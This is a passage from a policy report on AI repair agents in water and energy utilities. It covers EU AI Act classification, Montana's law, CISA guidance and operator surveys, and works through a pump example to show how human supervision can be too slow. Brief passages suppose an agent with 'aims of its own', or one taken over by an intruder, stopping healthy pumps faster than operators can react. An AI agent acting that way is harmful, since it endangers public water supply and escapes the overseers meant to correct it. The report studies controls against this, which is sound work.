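|---|---|
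| A fire alarm controller in a cloud data centre | Handling trouble tickets or optimising a data network |
| A pressure sensor in a water network | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
| Cameras and radar that guard an electricity site | Patrol robots in a heating plant that can only detect problems |

### Would a repair agent qualify?

None of the published examples for utilities is an AI that carries out repairs, but the European Commission's reasons for classifying other systems help to classify one. The patrol robots are not high-risk because they cannot intervene or fix faults. A system that warns of power cuts is not high-risk partly because it does not act by itself, so a false warning cannot cause a power cut. Because a repair agent does act by itself, and a wrong restart can stop the water supply, an agent that controls essential pumps is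 probably high-risk, at least at a designated utility.

Independent limits could change that answer. The pipeline tool is not high-risk partly because the pipeline's safety systems work without it. Similarly, if separate equipment keeps enough pumps running whatever the agent does, the agent's failure may not endanger anybody, in which case the high-risk duties would not apply. This gives operators a good incentive to make the agent harmless, since that is the surest way to avoid those duties. But the provider is the first to judge whether the agent is high-risk, and an optimistic judgement could go unchallenged until a regulator investigated.

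Microsoft's network agents resemble the ticket-handling and optimisation tools, so they would probably stay outside the high-risk class. The Swedish agent that defends water tanks by resetting machines is harder to classify. The draft excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, but the Commission's example of such AI is a monitor that works separately from the equipment controlling the grid, whereas the Swedish agent restarts the tank processes themselves.

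Some of the examples are hard to tell apart. McCann FitzGerald lists AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns. Another of the Commission's examples also detects anomalies in grid data, for a human operator to check, and the Commission says it has no direct safety function. A supplier could easily describe the same product either way.

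### Duties and dates

The provider of a high-risk system must document it, show that it meets the Act's requirements, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. Sharma and Pursiainen, who proposed the scheme described earlier for varying AI's authority by task, point out that the Act does not forbid fully automatic operation. It requires that the system be designed so that people can oversee it, and that those people have the competence, training and authority to do so. Where relevant, the system must also have built-in constraints that it cannot override. This last requirement is very close to bounded authority, but the Act does not specify how strict any constraint must be.

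These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. After the July changes, the European Parliament gives the date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in utilities. For AI embedded as a safety component in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

Many agents installed before the deadline may remain exempt for much longer. McCann FitzGerald explains that a high-risk system already in use on 2 December 2027 does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030, but a private water company that installs an agent in November 2027 could run it for years without complying.

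For an AI agent, the meaning of a "significant" change may matter more than the date. Suppliers often replace an agent's language model, sometimes several times a year. If a new model counts as a significant change, very few agents will stay exempt for long. Otherwise, an exempt agent could become far more capable and behave quite differently without coming under the Act.

### Montana and the federal government

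Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits government restrictions on people's freedom to own and use computers, but one section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. Whoever deploys the AI must write a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the section.

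The enacted text requires this policy only after the deployer has put the system to work. It does not require a way to switch the AI off, a human supervisor or any limit on what the AI may do. A utility could probably comply by writing a document that changes nothing at the plant, although a careful one would write a useful policy anyway.

At the federal level, CISA added guidance on zero trust for OT in April 2026, which, like the joint guidance, is advisory. Under zero trust, a network checks every request, including those from inside it. This helps stop an intruder who has taken over one machine from reaching others. It gives less protection against a repair agent that misuses its own permissions, because the agent's identity is genuine and it is allowed to make the request.

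A White House executive order on AI might lead to stronger rules. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) discusses how the order could reshape security standards and funding for essential services. In October, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked CISA for a binding directive. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that the proposal concerns equipment owned by federal agencies, which use more than 8,000 buildings. It would therefore not cover a city's waterworks, although the coalition's main example was a series of attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. NERC's binding rules on vendors' remote access do not cover waterworks either, because they apply to the high-voltage grid.

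Many of the devices in those attacks should not have been connected to the internet, or had default passwords or none. Security agencies have warned against both for years, so the attacks are some evidence that advice alone does not work well. But binding rules can be hard to follow. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, that operators cannot easily replace many old systems, or in some cases even isolate them, without disrupting service. Changing a default password is usually easy, though, so a binding rule could start with measures like that and give operators more time for the rest.

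### One pump agent under four sets of rules

Suppose a waterworks has 20 pumps at ten stations, and an agent built on a language model is allowed to restart any pump. The waterworks can lose four pumps without a dangerous drop in pressure.

| Rules | Binding? | What they ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | No | A person in the loop where possible, a fallback, and separate logging of the agent | When the agent may act alone |
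| Zero-trust guidance | No | A check on each request | Whether a permitted restart is wise |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027, if the agent is high-risk | Competent oversight and constraints the agent cannot override | How tight the constraints are |
| Montana's act | Yes, in Montana | A risk management policy | Nearly everything in the policy |

Suppose a faulty software update makes all 20 pumps appear to have stopped, and the agent prepares to restart them all. No rule in the table sets a numerical limit that would prevent this. Under a strict reading of the joint guidance, an operator might have to approve each restart, and would probably notice that 20 simultaneous failures are unlikely. The AI Act would let the agent act alone within its constraints. If those constraints allowed only four pumps to be out at once, the works would keep its pressure, but the Act does not require that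 limit. A policy that let the agent restart all 20 pumps would satisfy Montana's act.

Lawmakers could require each operator to state the worst its agent could do, name the equipment that enforces that limit, and test it. Writing a fixed limit of four pumps into a statute would not be sensible, because another works might be in trouble after losing one. The requirement would be closer to Lithuania's approach to solar farms, where a grid operator can refuse to connect a site that has not restricted remote control. An inspector can much more easily check whether a pump controller blocks a fifth restart than whether a policy is reasonable.

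If restarting these pumps is a safety decision, the agencies' warning about language models implies that a model should not make it. The utility could let the model diagnose the fault and have simple, conventional software decide whether a restart is safe. That software would need only the number of pumps running and the pressure in the mains. It could also protect the works from an intruder who had taken over the model, provided that it did not get its readings from the model.

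### Who takes over when the AI is off?

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It mainly argues that keeping essential services running through disruption should be a central aim of American AI security policy. It cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

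*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS survey that asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely in manual mode, without the central control system. Of those surveyed, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. The second figure may be the most worrying, since staff who don't know whether they can run their plant by hand have probably not tried recently.

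Security chiefs were much more confident. All those who answered expected their plants to survive a complete compromise of the office network, 62% of them by using manual controls for a time. This group was smaller and answered a slightly different question, so the two sets of answers are not directly comparable. The security chiefs also reported that only 58% of their emergency exercises required the participation of plant managers and frontline staff, who would have to operate the manual controls.

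The 15% figure describes the loss of all central control, so it doesn't directly apply to a utility that switches off one repair agent and still has its ordinary automation. Google's cooling AI hands over to the site's existing rules, and nobody has to run the chillers by hand. If only the AI is faulty, falling back to conventional automation is a realistic plan. The survey becomes relevant when the AI or an intruder may also have altered the control system, because staff then can't trust that automation.

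Staffing is one reason 48 hours is such a demanding test. Keeping one person at each of the waterworks' ten pumping stations takes 20 people a day working twelve-hour shifts. A utility with 24 operators could manage that for a few days, but it would need 42 to continue on a 40-hour week. It could borrow staff from neighbouring utilities, unless the same attack had hit them too.

In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents also said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe risk. Among organisations that tested their plans every year and had fully included industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Both figures are self-assessments, and organisations that can afford regular tests may also have better equipment. Even so, a test gives a utility better evidence than its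 own estimate, and it can begin with one pumping station for one shift.

### Supervisors who are too slow

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that infrastructure needs bounded autonomy because running it will always involve surprises. They say AI handles variations that resemble its training data well, but can fail to act, or act wrongly, when one failure sets off others in a way nobody has modelled. Giving a person an override is not enough, they argue, because stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis. They would allow AI more freedom where people can monitor it, interrupt it and take back control in time, and leave the decisions with the gravest consequences to people.

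The argument is conceptual, and no experiment supports it. The success of AI models in the Booz Allen tests suggests that the first half of the argument may be weakening, and a future model might well handle a novel crisis better than a tired operator. The case for limits would still hold, because an intruder can take over a very capable model, or the model may have aims of its own, and greater skill then makes the damage worse.

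A more practical objection is that people can't judge fast decisions in time. Sharma and Pursiainen accept this for grid balancing, where the AI would act alone within built-in safeguards. An operator deciding whether to replace a generator, by contrast, has plenty of time. The problem is with decisions that take seconds or minutes, where a supervisor is formally in charge but may learn of a mistake only after several more have followed.

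Suppose the agent starts stopping healthy pumps and leaving them off. The operator takes a minute to notice, three to work out what is happening and one to stop it. At one pump every 30 seconds, the agent will have stopped ten by then, and the works can lose only four. For supervision to prevent harm, the agent has to act slowly enough:

longest safe rate = pumps the works can lose ÷ time until someone stops the agent

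| Time until someone stops the agent | Fastest safe rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | One pump every 75 seconds |
| 1 hour | One pump every 15 minutes |
| 8 hours | One pump every 2 hours |

An agent that is safe under supervision by day may therefore act far too fast at night. A cap of four pumps out of service at once is better because it holds however long the operator takes to respond, as long as the pump controllers or a separate checker enforce it. The operator then doesn't have to react faster than the agent and can look for patterns the cap would miss, such as an agent repeatedly restarting the same healthy pump.

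Requiring approval before each restart removes the race, but the operator still has to use judgement. If the operator sees only the agent's own summary, the approval adds very little. The joint guidance recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage. For example, a separate meter measuring the current in a pump's motor would show whether the pump had stopped.

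Alarms can help supervisors too, but most alarms about a fairly reliable agent will be false. Suppose ten restarts in every 1,000 are wrong, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It will raise about 59 alarms, of which only nine will be real. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of alerts can overload operators and delay their response, and the agencies' guidance makes a similar point about false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the total to about 19 alarms, nearly half of them real. This may improve supervision more than adding a second operator would.

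Supervisors also lose the knowledge they need. If each of the 20 pumps fails once a month, ten operators would each do 24 restarts a year. An agent that handles 95% of the failures leaves each operator about one, which will tend to be unusually difficult. The utility could have operators do every fourth routine restart, giving each about six more a year. Repairs would take a little longer, but the people expected to overrule the agent would still know what a normal restart looks like.
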